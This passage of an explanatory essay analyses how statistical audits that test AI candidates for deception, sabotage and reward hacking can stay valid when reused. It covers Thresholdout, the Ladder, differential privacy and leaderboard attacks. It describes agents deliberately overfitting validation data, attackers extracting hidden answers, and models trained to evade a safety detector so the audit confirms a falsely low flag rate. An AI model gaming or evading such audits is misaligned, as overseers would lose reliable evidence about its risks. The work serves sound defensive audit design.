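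Some agents received a numerical score after each submission. Others received one bit, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight data sets, the agents with one-bit feedback did as well as the others on the holdout, or slightly better. The paper suggests that the agents were often choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to detect with a single bit.

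The error bound again comes from counting transcripts, but the pass mark rises with every improvement. The authors set a maximum of 50 submissions and 7 improvements in advance. Since the first submission always counts as an improvement, the first $j$ improvements can fall in at most $N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$ patterns. With $n$ validation examples, the model at the $j$-th improvement has a score within

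$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}$$

of its population value, where $\delta_j$ is the share of the total error probability assigned to that improvement.

With 5,000 examples and 95% confidence overall, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 points at the seventh, where there are about 14 million possible patterns. For the five classification data sets, a sharper bound for yes/no outcomes gives margins of roughly 0.6 to 2.5 points. The gaps between validation and holdout scores ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points and were within the margins on all five. The intervals were also narrow enough to separate the best models from earlier ones, which shows that the agents had made real progress.

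### Reproducing a strategy from a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues also tested whether a short description could capture the strategies that agents found using numerical scores. Whenever an agent improved on its best score, another instance of Claude condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent received this prompt and the training data, but not the validation set, the original code or any record of the search. For 38 of the 41 improvements, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it. The three failures were on image-classification tasks where the prompt left out necessary details. With a blank prompt, fresh agents only matched the first model in the original search, so the prompts carried useful information.

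These results support the idea that a successful strategy depends on only a small amount of information from the validation set, but they don't provide a useful guarantee for an audit of 2,000 items. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the paper's formula gives a margin of 31 points for a 32-token message. According to the paper, the formula is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, whereas the agents write in a compact technical shorthand. The formula also applies only to the model that the fresh agent trains, not to the original.

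A detailed audit could be reused if whoever trains the next candidate received only a much shorter message. One agent could read the full findings and choose one of eight remedies from a menu drawn up in advance, and a fresh agent that had seen only the chosen remedies could train the next candidate. In the running example, if auditing stops at the first pass, four consultations would involve $1+8+64+512=585$ possible candidates, which is within the limit, but a fifth would exceed it. This would be harder to arrange with human researchers, because those who read the findings usually can't forget them before planning the next training run.

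### When the agents overfitted on purpose

If short prompts can't carry the details of a validation set, gains from overfitting should disappear when a fresh agent tries to reproduce them. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents full access to the validation examples, told them to maximise their validation scores, made some validation sets smaller, and added wrong labels to two data sets. The agents responded by training on the validation examples.

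In 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. The authors then had fresh agents try to reproduce each result from a prompt of up to 128 tokens, and flagged a model if the reproduction fell more than 5% short of the original validation result. This flagged all 38 overfitted models and 6 of the other 64. The overfitting was blatant, and it required access that a developer doesn't have in a reserved audit. The authors did not aim to cover subtler overuse, so the result doesn't show whether the method would detect information leaking slowly through a series of verdicts.

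The paper's guarantees also require the limits on submissions and improvements to be set before the experiment, because choosing them after seeing the transcript would invalidate the bound. Information about the validation set must not reach the agent by any other route. A language model may have memorised some of the validation data during its original training, and an agent may load a pretrained model that has already seen it. The paper banned pretrained models on tasks where this was a concern, such as ImageNet. It argues that memorisation is unlikely to explain its results, since the agents improved gradually over many attempts, but accepts that only data collected after the model's training would address the problem more directly.

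Researchers already know many ways to improve scores on all eight data sets, so an agent that receives "no improvement" can try another optimiser or a larger network. There may be no standard fixes like these for a hidden objective, and the experiments did not test whether one-bit feedback is enough to find and remove one.

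## Can added noise make a reserved audit reusable?

An auditor who counts transcripts has to keep reports short. An auditor can instead keep giving scores but add random noise to them, so that each report depends very little on any single audit item. A developer who sees only these reports can't do much to fit a model to the items. The standard measure of this dependence is *differential privacy*, which computer scientists invented to protect people whose records are in a database. In an audit, the protected records are the audit items.

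### What differential privacy requires

Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that takes a set of $n$ items and produces an output, such as a report. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two item sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one item, and for any collection $O$ of possible outputs,

$$P(M(S)\in O)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(S')\in O)+\delta.$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, replacing one item barely changes the probability of any result.

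An exact pass/fail verdict does not meet this definition in any useful sense. In the running example, a candidate with 200 flags passes and one with 201 fails, so replacing a single item can change the probability of a pass from 1 to 0. Suppose the auditor adds noise to the flag rate before comparing it with the 10% threshold. The noise has a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and a scale of 1 percentage point. The candidate with 200 flags then passes with probability 50% and the one with 201 flags with probability 47.6%, a difference of a factor of $e^{0.05}$. Replacing one item cannot change the probability of either verdict by a larger factor, so the noisy verdict satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0$.

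### Why a noisy report prevents overfitting

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, give a short proof based on swapping one item for another. For an audit, it goes like this:

1. The auditor draws the items and sends a noisy report, and the developer builds the next candidate. Pick any one of the items and call it $x$.
2. Imagine a second run in which a fresh item took the place of $x$ in the audit. By differential privacy, the probability that the developer builds a candidate flagged on $x$ is almost the same in both runs.
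3. In the second run, $x$ had no influence on the candidate. It is therefore a fresh item for that candidate, and the chance of a flag on it is the candidate's expected population value.
4. In the first run, then, the chance of a flag on $x$ must also be close to the expected population value. This is true of every item, so it is true of the measured flag rate, which is their average.

The proof bounds the expected gap between measured and population rates by $e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta$, which is 5.1 percentage points for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0$. The same argument gives a tighter bound when flags are rare. For example, if the population rate averages 10%, the measured rate averages at least 9.5%.

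Step 2 relies on a property called *post-processing*. The report satisfies the definition, and the developer's next candidate depends on the items only through the report, so the choice of candidate also satisfies the definition, however clever or hostile the developer is.

### What happens over a series of consultations

The protection weakens gradually as reports accumulate. Replacing one item in the set changes the probability of the first report by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$. Given that report, the developer builds the same candidate whichever item was in the set, so the probability of the second report changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$. The probability of both reports together therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$, so the $\varepsilon$ values add. This property is called *adaptive composition*. Dwork and colleagues point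 out that the older notions of stability in learning theory lack it, so a series of procedures that are each stable in those senses may be unstable as a whole.

A more careful argument gives a smaller total. One report may make it slightly more likely that a given item is in the audit and another slightly less, and over a long series these effects partly cancel. For $k$ reports with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta=0$, the total is

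$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1),$$

at the price of a small probability $\delta'$. With $\delta'$ at one in 10,000, this beats plain addition only from about the 19th consultation, so it does nothing for an auditor who expects ten.

The $\sqrt{k}$ saving mentioned earlier comes from the square root in this formula. The noise method of Dwork and colleagues needs about $\sqrt{k}/\tau^{2.5}$ items for a tolerance of $\tau$, ignoring constants and logarithms, and Bassily and colleagues reduced this to $\sqrt{k}/\tau^2$. Quadrupling the number of consultations at the same tolerance only doubles the number of items needed.

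Adding noise limits how much a report depends on any single item, whereas shortening a report limits how many different results it can give. A noisy score reported to twelve decimal places can therefore be differentially private even though a one-bit exact verdict is not. Dwork and colleagues cover both cases with *max-information*, which measures how much a report can raise the probability of any particular item set. Max-information adds up over a series of consultations, so an auditor could give noisy scores in some and bare verdicts in others and still obtain one overall guarantee. Their bound for noisy scores requires differential privacy with $\delta=0$.

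### From an average to a guarantee

The swapping proof controls only an average, but the auditor in the running example wants 95% confidence for all verdicts together. A theorem that turns differential privacy into such a guarantee is called a *transfer theorem*.

Bassily and colleagues prove their result by imagining many copies of the whole interaction, each on its own independent data, and a monitor that has access to the true population values and picks the worst answer from all the copies. If each copy had a small chance of giving a bad answer, the monitor would probably find one. But the monitor's choice is differentially private, and by a version of the swapping argument, such a choice can't reliably pick out answers that misrepresent the population.

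*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler proof with better constants. Once all the reports are out, the proof replaces the auditor's items with a set drawn at random from those that could have led to the same reports, with likelier sets drawn more often. Nothing distinguishes the two sets statistically, so the reports must be about as accurate for the replacement as for the original. Each reported score must therefore be close to the average flag rate over all such sets. Differential privacy keeps that average close to the population value by limiting what the reports reveal about which items the auditor holds.

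Suppose every reported score is within $\alpha$ of the measured flag rate, except with probability $p$, and the whole series is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private. Their theorem says that, for any positive $c$ and $d$, the probability that some reported score is more than

$$\alpha+(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+c+2d$$

from its population value is at most $p/c+\delta/d$. More noise increases $\alpha$ and reduces $\varepsilon$, so the auditor has to find the best compromise.

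### Noise against fresh items

The theorem's square-root scaling does not show whether noise is worth using on an audit of realistic size. The simple alternative is to split the items and use a fresh set for each candidate. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) reports that even optimised bounds for noise beat splitting only when the data set and the number of rounds are both large, and calls this a major obstacle to practical use.

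Both papers give formulas with explicit constants for the *Gaussian mechanism*, which adds normally distributed noise to every answer. The table puts audit-sized numbers into those formulas, an application that neither paper makes. It shows how many scores an auditor could report with 95% confidence that all of them are within the tolerance. Unlike the running example, it counts errors in both directions, as the papers do. (The noise term printed in Rogers and colleagues' theorem is half of what their stated variance implies, so the table uses twice the printed term.)

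| Method | 2,000 items, 5 points | 2,000 items, 10 points | 100,000 items, 5 points | 100,000 items, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, bound of Jung and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 11 | about 150 |
| Noise, bound of Rogers and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 16 | about 260 |
| Fresh set for each candidate | 2 | 7 | 63 | about 220 |
| Score rounded to whole points, no noise | 1 | 8 | 87 | about 390 |

Adding noise is useless for an audit of 2,000 items because the guarantees are too loose. The bound from Jung and colleagues guarantees even a single noisy score only to within about 18 points, and the other bound gives about 19. Guaranteeing one noisy score to within 5 points would take more than 26,000 items, whereas a flag rate without added noise needs only 738 items.

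With 100,000 items and a tolerance of 5 points, noise still allows clearly fewer consultations than splitting. At 10 points, it allows more under one bound and fewer under the other. Rounding, with the transcript count from the previous section, allows more than noise in every column where either gives a guarantee. With enough items, noise must allow the most, because its limit grows with the square of the number of items, while the other limits grow roughly in proportion to that number. At a tolerance of 5 points, noise overtakes splitting between 330,000 and 600,000 items, depending on the bound. By then both methods allow well over 150 consultations, more than anyone retraining a large model is likely to need.

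A better proof might tighten the upper bound on error, but perhaps not by much. Rogers and colleagues built a deliberately damaging query for the Gaussian mechanism and tried it on 5,000 records. The error it caused was within a factor of 2.5 of their upper bound, even after 50,000 queries.

### Wrong verdicts near the pass mark

Noise also makes individual verdicts less reliable. For one noisy score on 2,000 items, the best setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A candidate with a measured flag rate of 12% should fail, but the noise makes it pass 16% of the time. A candidate measured at 8% should pass, but fails equally often. Sampling error at a flag rate of 10% is about 0.7 points, so the added noise is about three times as large.

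A wrong pass is the more serious mistake, because it may lead to the release of a model that the audit had correctly flagged. The auditor could compensate by lowering the pass mark. With a mark of about 5.3%, a candidate measured at exactly 10% would have a 1% chance of passing, but a candidate measured at 4% would fail a quarter of the time.

The developer could also submit the same failed model again. If the auditor draws new noise each time, the candidate measured at 12% has a 58% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The auditor can prevent this by storing the first answer for each model and repeating it, but the developer could get round that by retraining the model very slightly. Each attempt counts as a consultation, so the accuracy guarantee for the scores accounts for it, but the guarantee does not determine which side of the pass mark a close score will fall on.

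In an audit of 100,000 items set up for 11 scores, the noise has a standard deviation of about half a point, which is much more tolerable but still about five times the sampling error.

### Thresholdout

In the Gaussian mechanism, every answer uses up some of the protection. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called *Thresholdout* that charges only for some of them. It uses two data sets, one that the analyst can inspect freely and a holdout that only the algorithm can read. For an audit, these would be an *open set* of items, available to developers, and the reserved set. The auditor would then proceed as follows:

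1. Before the first consultation, choose a threshold (4 points, say), a noise scale $\sigma$ and a budget $B$, which is the number of disagreements allowed. Add Laplace noise of scale $2\sigma$ to the threshold.
2. For each candidate, compute the flag rate on the open set and on the reserved set.
3. Add fresh noise of scale $4\sigma$ to the threshold, for this comparison only, and check whether the two rates differ by more than the result.
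4. If they don't, report the open rate. The developer could have computed this number alone, so the only news is that the reserved set roughly agrees with it.
5. If they do, report the reserved rate with noise of scale $\sigma$ added. Take 1 from the budget and draw new noise for the threshold in step 1.
6. Once the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

Steps 3 to 5 use the *sparse vector* technique from differential privacy, in which comparisons below the threshold add nothing to the privacy loss. The whole procedure is differentially private with $\varepsilon=2B/(\sigma n)$ and $\delta=0$, where $n$ is the size of the reserved set. The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula and enters the final guarantee only through a logarithm. In principle the number of consultations can be exponential in $n$, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than $n^2$.

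For ten candidates, one disagreement, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 4.1 million reserved items. Dwork and colleagues say that the parameter values in their proof aren't meant for direct use, so it is more practical to calculate how much noise a 2,000-item audit would need. If a differentially private procedure with $\delta=0$ chooses a candidate, the chance that the candidate's measured and population values differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $6e^{-\varepsilon^2n}$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $n=2{,}000$, this bound is 4%. To achieve that $\varepsilon$ with a budget of one disagreement, $\sigma$ must be 2 points. The combined noise in the comparison then has a standard deviation of more than 12 points, which would hide almost any gap an auditor would want to find.

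At 100,000 items, the same calculation gives noise of 0.25 points for one disagreement and 2.5 points for ten. An audit of that size could reasonably use Thresholdout if disagreements were rare.

### The experiment on random data

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on the coin-flip data described earlier, with 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 for the holdout. They repeated the experiment 100 times, both with an ordinary holdout and with Thresholdout set to a threshold of 4 points and noise of 1 point. They used normal noise instead of Laplace noise, and set both the threshold and the noise lower than the proof requires.

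| How the accuracy was measured, with 500 attributes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary holdout, reused | over 63% |
| Thresholdout | plotted without a stated figure; no overfitting, with an error of up to 4 points where training and holdout scores agree |
| Fresh data | about 50%, since the labels are coin flips |

For most attributes, the correlation in the training data was within 4 points of that in the holdout, so Thresholdout returned the training figure. The analyst therefore learned almost nothing about the holdout while choosing attributes. The finished classifier did so much better on the training data than on the holdout that Thresholdout reported a noisy holdout score.

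In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal: the average of each was shifted 0.06 standard deviations towards the correct label. By a standard calculation, the best possible classifier for this data is right about 60.6% of the time. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier without overfitting, which shows that Thresholdout does not prevent overfitting by hiding all useful information.

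Both experiments used five times as many holdout records as the running example has audit items, and the analyst followed a fixed procedure and wasn't trying to defeat the algorithm. The results therefore show that Thresholdout can work with far less noise than the proof requires, but they don't show that it always will.

### Pairing an open audit with a reserved one

As with the diagnostic items described earlier, developers can see everything in the open set and try repairs on it as often as they like without using up the reserved items. They use the reserved set to check whether their apparent progress is real.

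The theorem requires that the reserved items be independent draws from the population the auditor cares about, and that developers learn nothing about them except through the algorithm. It places no requirements on the open items. Dwork and colleagues remark that the guarantee holds however the first estimate is produced, so it would hold even if developers had trained on every open item or had simply guessed the flag rate.

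A poorly chosen open set would still waste the budget. If the open items are last year's prompts and the reserved items are new, the flag rates may differ by more than the threshold for every candidate. Each consultation would then count as a disagreement even though nobody had overfitted. The auditor should draw all the items from the same source and divide them at random between the two sets. The open set also has to be large enough to give a stable flag rate.

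An auditor worried only about models that look too good can use the one-sided version that Dwork and colleagues also describe. It draws on the audit's budget only when the reserved flag rate exceeds the open one by more than the threshold, so a candidate that does better on the reserved items uses none of it.

The detector poses a harder problem, because developers can work against it every day if the open audit uses the same one as the reserved audit. A model that learned to evade the detector in general would get a low flag rate on both sets, and because the two rates agreed, the auditor would confirm the low rate. Thresholdout would have worked correctly, since the measured rate does hold on fresh items. The design keeps the items in reserve but exposes the detector, which many people wanted to protect.

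Using a different detector for the open audit would avoid this, and the theorem would still apply. But two detectors agree closely only if they respond to the same things at about the same rate. If they don't, their disagreements will soon use up the budget. An auditor could look for a pair that usually agree on honest models, but it would take experiments to tell whether the pair would keep agreeing once developers trained against one of them.

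### The same design without noise

For a small audit, the open-plus-reserved design works better without noise. Dwork and colleagues note that the comparison in Thresholdout can serve as a yes/no question for SparseValidate, their algorithm based on counting transcripts. A run of "agree" answers then counts the same way as the run of failures before a first pass.

In the running example, say the auditor has 2,000 open items and 2,000 reserved ones, and reports a disagreement if the reserved flag rate is more than 3 points above the open one. If the auditor retires the reserved items at the first disagreement, the earlier limit of 1,101 consultations applies. The guarantee is looser, because the 3 points are added to the usual 5. If a candidate has an open flag rate of 7% and the auditor reports "agree", its population flag rate is at most 15%. An honest candidate with a 7% flag rate would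 produce a disagreement by chance only about once in 10,000 consultations.

Continuing to use the reserved items after a disagreement sharply lowers the limit on consultations. The limit is 46 if the auditor says only "disagree" and retires the items at the second disagreement. It falls to 5 if the auditor also gives the flag rate on the reserved items in whole percentage points.

Rogers and colleagues developed this idea into a method called *Guess and Check*. The analyst may use any technique to guess an answer and a margin of error, and the method tests the guess on a holdout. If the holdout supports the guess, the analyst learns only that it passed. Otherwise the analyst gets a rounded holdout answer, and the method uses wider margins from then on. The number of questions has no fixed limit, but the margins can eventually become too wide to be useful.

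In the paper's tests, Guess and Check did better than splitting with 2,000 or more records. In one run with 30,000 records, the check failed 4 times in 40,000 queries, and the certified margin was nearly always within a factor of 2 of the true error. Most of the queries were random and did not depend on earlier answers, and harder adaptive queries came at ever longer intervals, so the tests were much less demanding than a deliberate attack. A development team that keeps tuning against its open audit would probably cause failures more often, which would widen the margins faster.

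## What changes when an audit reports on several risks at once?

In the running example, the auditor measures a single flag rate. A real audit is more likely to test for several problems, such as deception, sabotage and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how it is awarded). One candidate may then do best on the deception test and another on the sabotage test. This matters because a well-known explanation for why reused tests stay reliable assumes a single ranking with one leader.

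### One score: the Ladder

As well as the majority-vote attack, Blum and Hardt devised a defence for machine-learning competitions. Their *Ladder* publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. For an audit, where a low flag rate is good, it would work like this:

1. Before the first consultation, the auditor chooses a step size $\eta$, such as 5 percentage points.
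2. The auditor publishes the first candidate's flag rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of $\eta$.
3. If a later candidate's measured rate is more than $\eta$ below the last published rate, the auditor publishes the new rate, rounded in the same way.
4. Otherwise, the auditor repeats the last published rate.

A developer whose new candidate is slightly better than the leader therefore gets the same answer as one whose candidate is much worse.

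The Ladder guarantees less than the methods described so far. Let $p_i$ be the population value of candidate $i$, and $r_t$ the rate published after consultation $t$. The Ladder keeps the *leaderboard error* small, which is

$$\max_{t\le k}\;\Big|\min_{i\le t}p_i-r_t\Big|.$$

The published rate must be close to the population value of the best candidate so far, but the auditor gives no estimate for the others. The impossibility results of Hardt and Ullman and of Steinke and Ullman don't apply, because they concern auditors who must answer every query accurately.

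Tracking only the best candidate is easier because the published rate can fall only a limited number of times. With steps of 5 points, it can fall at most 20 times, however many candidates the developer submits. The whole transcript can be reconstructed from when the rate fell and to what value. Blum and Hardt show that, for $k$ submissions and a step size of $\eta$, this takes at most $(1/\eta+2)\log_2(4k/\eta)$ bits, so the number of possible candidates grows as a power of $k$, not exponentially. A larger step makes the transcript shorter but the published rate coarser. The best step size gives a leaderboard error of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ on $n$ items. No method can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even if the developer names all the candidates in advance.

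The majority vote works poorly against the Ladder because the Ladder gives useful feedback only when a list sets a new record, and each record makes the next one less likely. An attacker who submits $k$ random lists therefore gets useful feedback on only about $\log k$ of them.

For an audit of 2,000 items, the published theorem is too loose to help. Even with ten candidates and the best step size, it guarantees the leading rate only to within about 23 points. Counting the transcripts directly gives a better result. Suppose the auditor sorts flag rates into four bands: up to 5%, 5–10%, 10–15% and above 15%. Announcing each candidate's band allows 5 valid consultations with 2,000 items and 13 with 4,000. Announcing only the best band that any candidate has reached, which is a simplified Ladder, allows 11 and 153. (These figures use the same union bound as the earlier limits and don't come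 from Blum and Hardt.)

The Ladder seems to do little harm when nobody is attacking it. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that needs no preset step size and compares each submission with the leader using a significance test. They used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) simulates an attacker who sees only the scores from a hidden data set. With raw scores, the gap between reused and fresh data was about twice the paper's allowance for sampling error, and the attack succeeded in all 20 runs. A Ladder-style rule kept the gap within the allowance.

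Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may often follow the Ladder without knowing it. If they use a test only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best, they ignore the small differences that cause overfitting. Bertran and colleagues imposed a one-bit version of this rule on their research agents.

### Adding noise to the Ladder

*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes how an attacker can exploit the Ladder by knowing the hidden answers to a few easy questions. The attacker deliberately gets these wrong at first, then corrects a few more in each submission. The submissions keep setting records even though the rest of their answers are random, so the attacker keeps getting scores to use in a majority vote.

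Hardt's *Shaky Ladder* adds random noise both to the comparison with the leader and to any score it publishes. This reduces the error from order $n^{-1/3}$ to order $n^{-2/5}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving the error requires about 5.7 times as many items instead of eight. Hardt also proves that $n^{-1/3}$ is the best possible rate for any method whose published scores stay close to the raw ones. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt n$ mostly neutralised the majority vote. On 2,000 items, that standard deviation is several points, comparable to the whole tolerance in the running example.

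### Separate verdicts on five risks

Suppose the audit has five detectors, one for each risk, and runs them all on the same 2,000 items. A candidate passes if its flag rate is at most 10% on every risk. The verdicts are valid if, with 95% probability, no candidate's flag rate is more than 5 points too low on any risk. Since each candidate now has five rates that could be wrong, the error allowance covers 220 possible candidates, down from 1,101.

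How quickly the developer reaches that number depends on how much the auditor says about failures. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), which concerns language models that search for better programs, gives a general formula for counting candidates. If report $i$ can take $F_i$ different forms, the number of possible candidates in $k$ consultations is at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\;\prod_{i<t}F_i.$$

The table applies the formula to the five-risk audit, assuming the auditor retires the items as soon as a candidate passes on all five risks.

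| What the developer learns about a failed candidate | Possible reports | Limit with 2,000 items | Limit with 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | 1 | 220 | about 4.9 million |
| Which risk had the highest flag rate | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Pass or fail on each risk | 31 | 2 | 5 |
| All five rates in whole percentage points | about 10 billion | 1 | 1 |

Reporting separate verdicts would lower the limit on consultations less if each risk had its own items. Suppose the deception detector has its own 2,000 items, the sabotage detector has another 2,000, and so on. The sabotage verdicts then give no new information about the deception items, because the two sets are independent. If every other set is held fixed, a candidate depends on the deception items only through the earlier deception verdicts, each of which has only two possible values. This raises the limit from 2 consultations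 to 7.

That audit uses 10,000 items in total. Running all five detectors on one shared set of 10,000 would allow 14 consultations, but only if every item is a suitable test for every risk. A scenario in which a model could sabotage code, for example, may give it no opportunity to deceive a user.

### Several ways to be best

Allouah and Duchi show that a Ladder that reports only improvements works much less well when people can combine the criteria in different ways, so an auditor may not be able to avoid most of this problem by using one.

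Allouah and Duchi study a *weighted leaderboard*. A model's *profile* is its list of population scores on $d$ criteria, with lower scores being better. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user chooses a weighting, a set of $d$ non-negative weights that sum to 1. The evaluator replies with an estimate of the best weighted score of any model so far. With one criterion, this is the problem the Ladder solves. An audit report that lists all five flag rates reveals at least as much as this leaderboard, because readers can apply whatever weights they like. Allouah and Duchi's negative results therefore also apply to such reports.

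What matters is how many models can take the lead. For a chosen margin $\gamma$, the *frontier capacity* is the length of the longest sequence of profiles in which each one beats all the earlier ones by at least $\gamma$ under some permitted weighting. Allouah and Duchi give an example with three profiles, which here become flag rates for two risks:

| Candidate | Deception | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
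| A | 10% | 90% |
| B | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 10% |

With equal weights, A scores 50% and B scores 40%, and the lower score puts B ahead by 10 points. C also scores 50%, so an ordinary Ladder would not report it. But if a user gives all the weight to sabotage, C scores 10% and B scores 40%, so C leads by 30 points. B and C each set a record by at least 10 points, even though C is no better than A on average.

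With a single score, the margin limits how often the leader can change, because a rate between 0 and 100% can fall by 10 points at most ten times. If users can weight the criteria freely, the number of possible leaders can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, even at a fixed margin.

An attacker can use these changes of leader to extract information that the leaderboard was supposed to hide:

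1. The attacker prepares a sequence of profiles in which each will take the lead under some known weighting.
2. To ask about the average of any function over the population, the attacker submits a model with the next profile in the sequence, shifted slightly by an amount that depends on that average.
3. The shift is too small to cost the model its lead, so the leaderboard reports this model's score.
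4. The attacker subtracts the known part of the score and reads off the average.

Each submission gets an answer this way, so the leaderboard is as hard to keep accurate as a system that answers every adaptive query.

### From logarithm to square root

For a fixed accuracy and confidence, Allouah and Duchi find that the number of items $n_\star$ needed for $k$ submissions is

$$n_\star=\begin{cases}\Theta_d(\log k) & \text{for any fixed number of criteria } d,\\[2pt] \Theta(\sqrt k) & \text{when } d\ge C\log k,\end{cases}$$

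where $\Theta$ means "of the same order as", the subscript $d$ allows the hidden constant to depend on the number of criteria, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. In the first case, a hundred times as many candidates requires only a fixed number of extra items. In the second, it requires ten times as many items. Between the two cases, the cost of adaptive choices grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

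The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, so even a small number of criteria may be enough to reach the harder case. But without a value for $C$, we can't tell from the theorem whether seven risks would be enough. The theorem also describes growth over long series of submissions, so the counts in the five-risk table are more informative for an audit with ten candidates.

Allouah and Duchi prove that the $\sqrt k$ penalty remains when there are many criteria, even if the evaluator hides the scores and names only an approximately best model. Their attacker submits models in pairs. One contains the unknown average and the other a known guess, and a new profile ensures that no earlier model can beat either of them. The winner shows whether the average is above or below the guess. The attacker then guesses the midpoint of the remaining range and repeats until the answer is precise enough.

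The penalty for reporting on several risks is much smaller if each comparison uses only one criterion. The frontier capacity is then $1+d\lfloor1/\gamma\rfloor$, or 101 for five risks and a margin of 5 points, because each risk has its own record that can fall at most 20 times. The $\sqrt k$ penalty now appears only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reached a similar conclusion about competition entrants with several accounts. With $M$ accounts, the Ladder needs on the order of $M/\varepsilon^3$ samples for an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms. An auditor who runs a separate Ladder for each risk is in much the same position, with risks in place of accounts.

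Allouah and Duchi also designed a *Frontier Ladder* for weighted comparisons. It keeps a set of published profiles and adds a new one, with noise, only if a noisy test shows that it improves on the set by a margin under some permitted weighting. The test has to cover every permitted weighting because a test of only the current one might discard a candidate with a poor deception score that a later user would have chosen for its low sabotage score.

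For a fixed accuracy, the Frontier Ladder's sample size nearly matches the theoretical minimum as the number of submissions grows. But its constants are so large that, with five risks, ten candidates and a tolerance of 5 points, the published algorithm's settings would require more than a billion items. Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler methods could work at realistic sample sizes.

### Attacks on four benchmarks

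In the router attack described earlier, the attacker saw a router's overall score only when it set a new record. Allouah and Duchi ran the same attack on the same four language-model benchmarks with *Pareto feedback*, in which the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one.

A *false winner* is a final majority-vote router that matches or beats every genuine model on the reused examples but not on held-out ones. The table shows how often false winners occurred in 250 trials per benchmark, each with a different random split of the examples.

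| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router came first on the held-out examples in any trial, so every first place was spurious. The 90th percentile of the largest gap between published and held-out scores averaged 8.4 points with Pareto feedback and 4.1 points with a single score.

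The results on HELM Lite show why the type of feedback matters. The Pareto attacker saw the task scores of nearly 13,000 random routers in an average trial. With a single score, random routers set only two records across all 250 trials, so the attacker had almost nothing to combine.

On HELM Capabilities, requiring a minimum improvement of 0.5 points before releasing a profile reduced the false-winner rate to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with a single score. Larger minimums reduced it further, but they kept some real improvements off the leaderboard and made its published scores less accurate.

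The attack depended on conditions that a reserved audit would not normally provide. The attacker needed two strong models that tended to fail on different prompts, and chose them using a separate set of scored examples. Scoring routers also takes very little compute, because the attacker can use saved answers without running either model. The number of genuine competitors ranged from 68 on HELM Capabilities to only seven on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where first place was presumably easier to reach.

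### How closely an audit resembles a leaderboard

The comparison fits best when every candidate has failed and the developer must choose one to build on. If one has a low rate of deception and another a low rate of sabotage, the choice depends on how much each risk matters. A team that sees all the flag rates can try different weightings, and may keep a candidate that leads under one weighting only by chance. Colleagues with different priorities may prefer different candidates, and each of these preferences can influence the next round of training.

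The comparison is looser for the pass itself, because a fixed pass mark does not depend on earlier candidates. Candidate C had the lowest sabotage rate in the example, but it would still fail because of its 90% rate for deception. If the auditor reports only the overall verdict, the report remains a single bit however many risks the audit covers. Extra risks still use up some of the error allowance, since more flag rates can be wrong, but they multiply the number of possible transcripts only when the auditor reports on the risks separately.

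Developers also have much less freedom than the attacker in the proof, who can choose any profile. Retraining may move several flag rates together, for instance if greater honesty reduces both deception and reward hacking. Few candidates might then take a clear lead under any weighting. Allouah and Duchi suggest that such limited variety could explain why benchmarks stay reliable in practice, but they leave the question open. Nobody appears to have measured the frontier capacity of a real series of retrained models, for benchmarks or for audits.

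### How much detail is worth giving

The more risks an audit covers, the less a "fail" alone helps the developer. A model that sabotages code probably needs different training from one that flatters its users, so a developer who doesn't know which problem the audit found may train against the wrong one.

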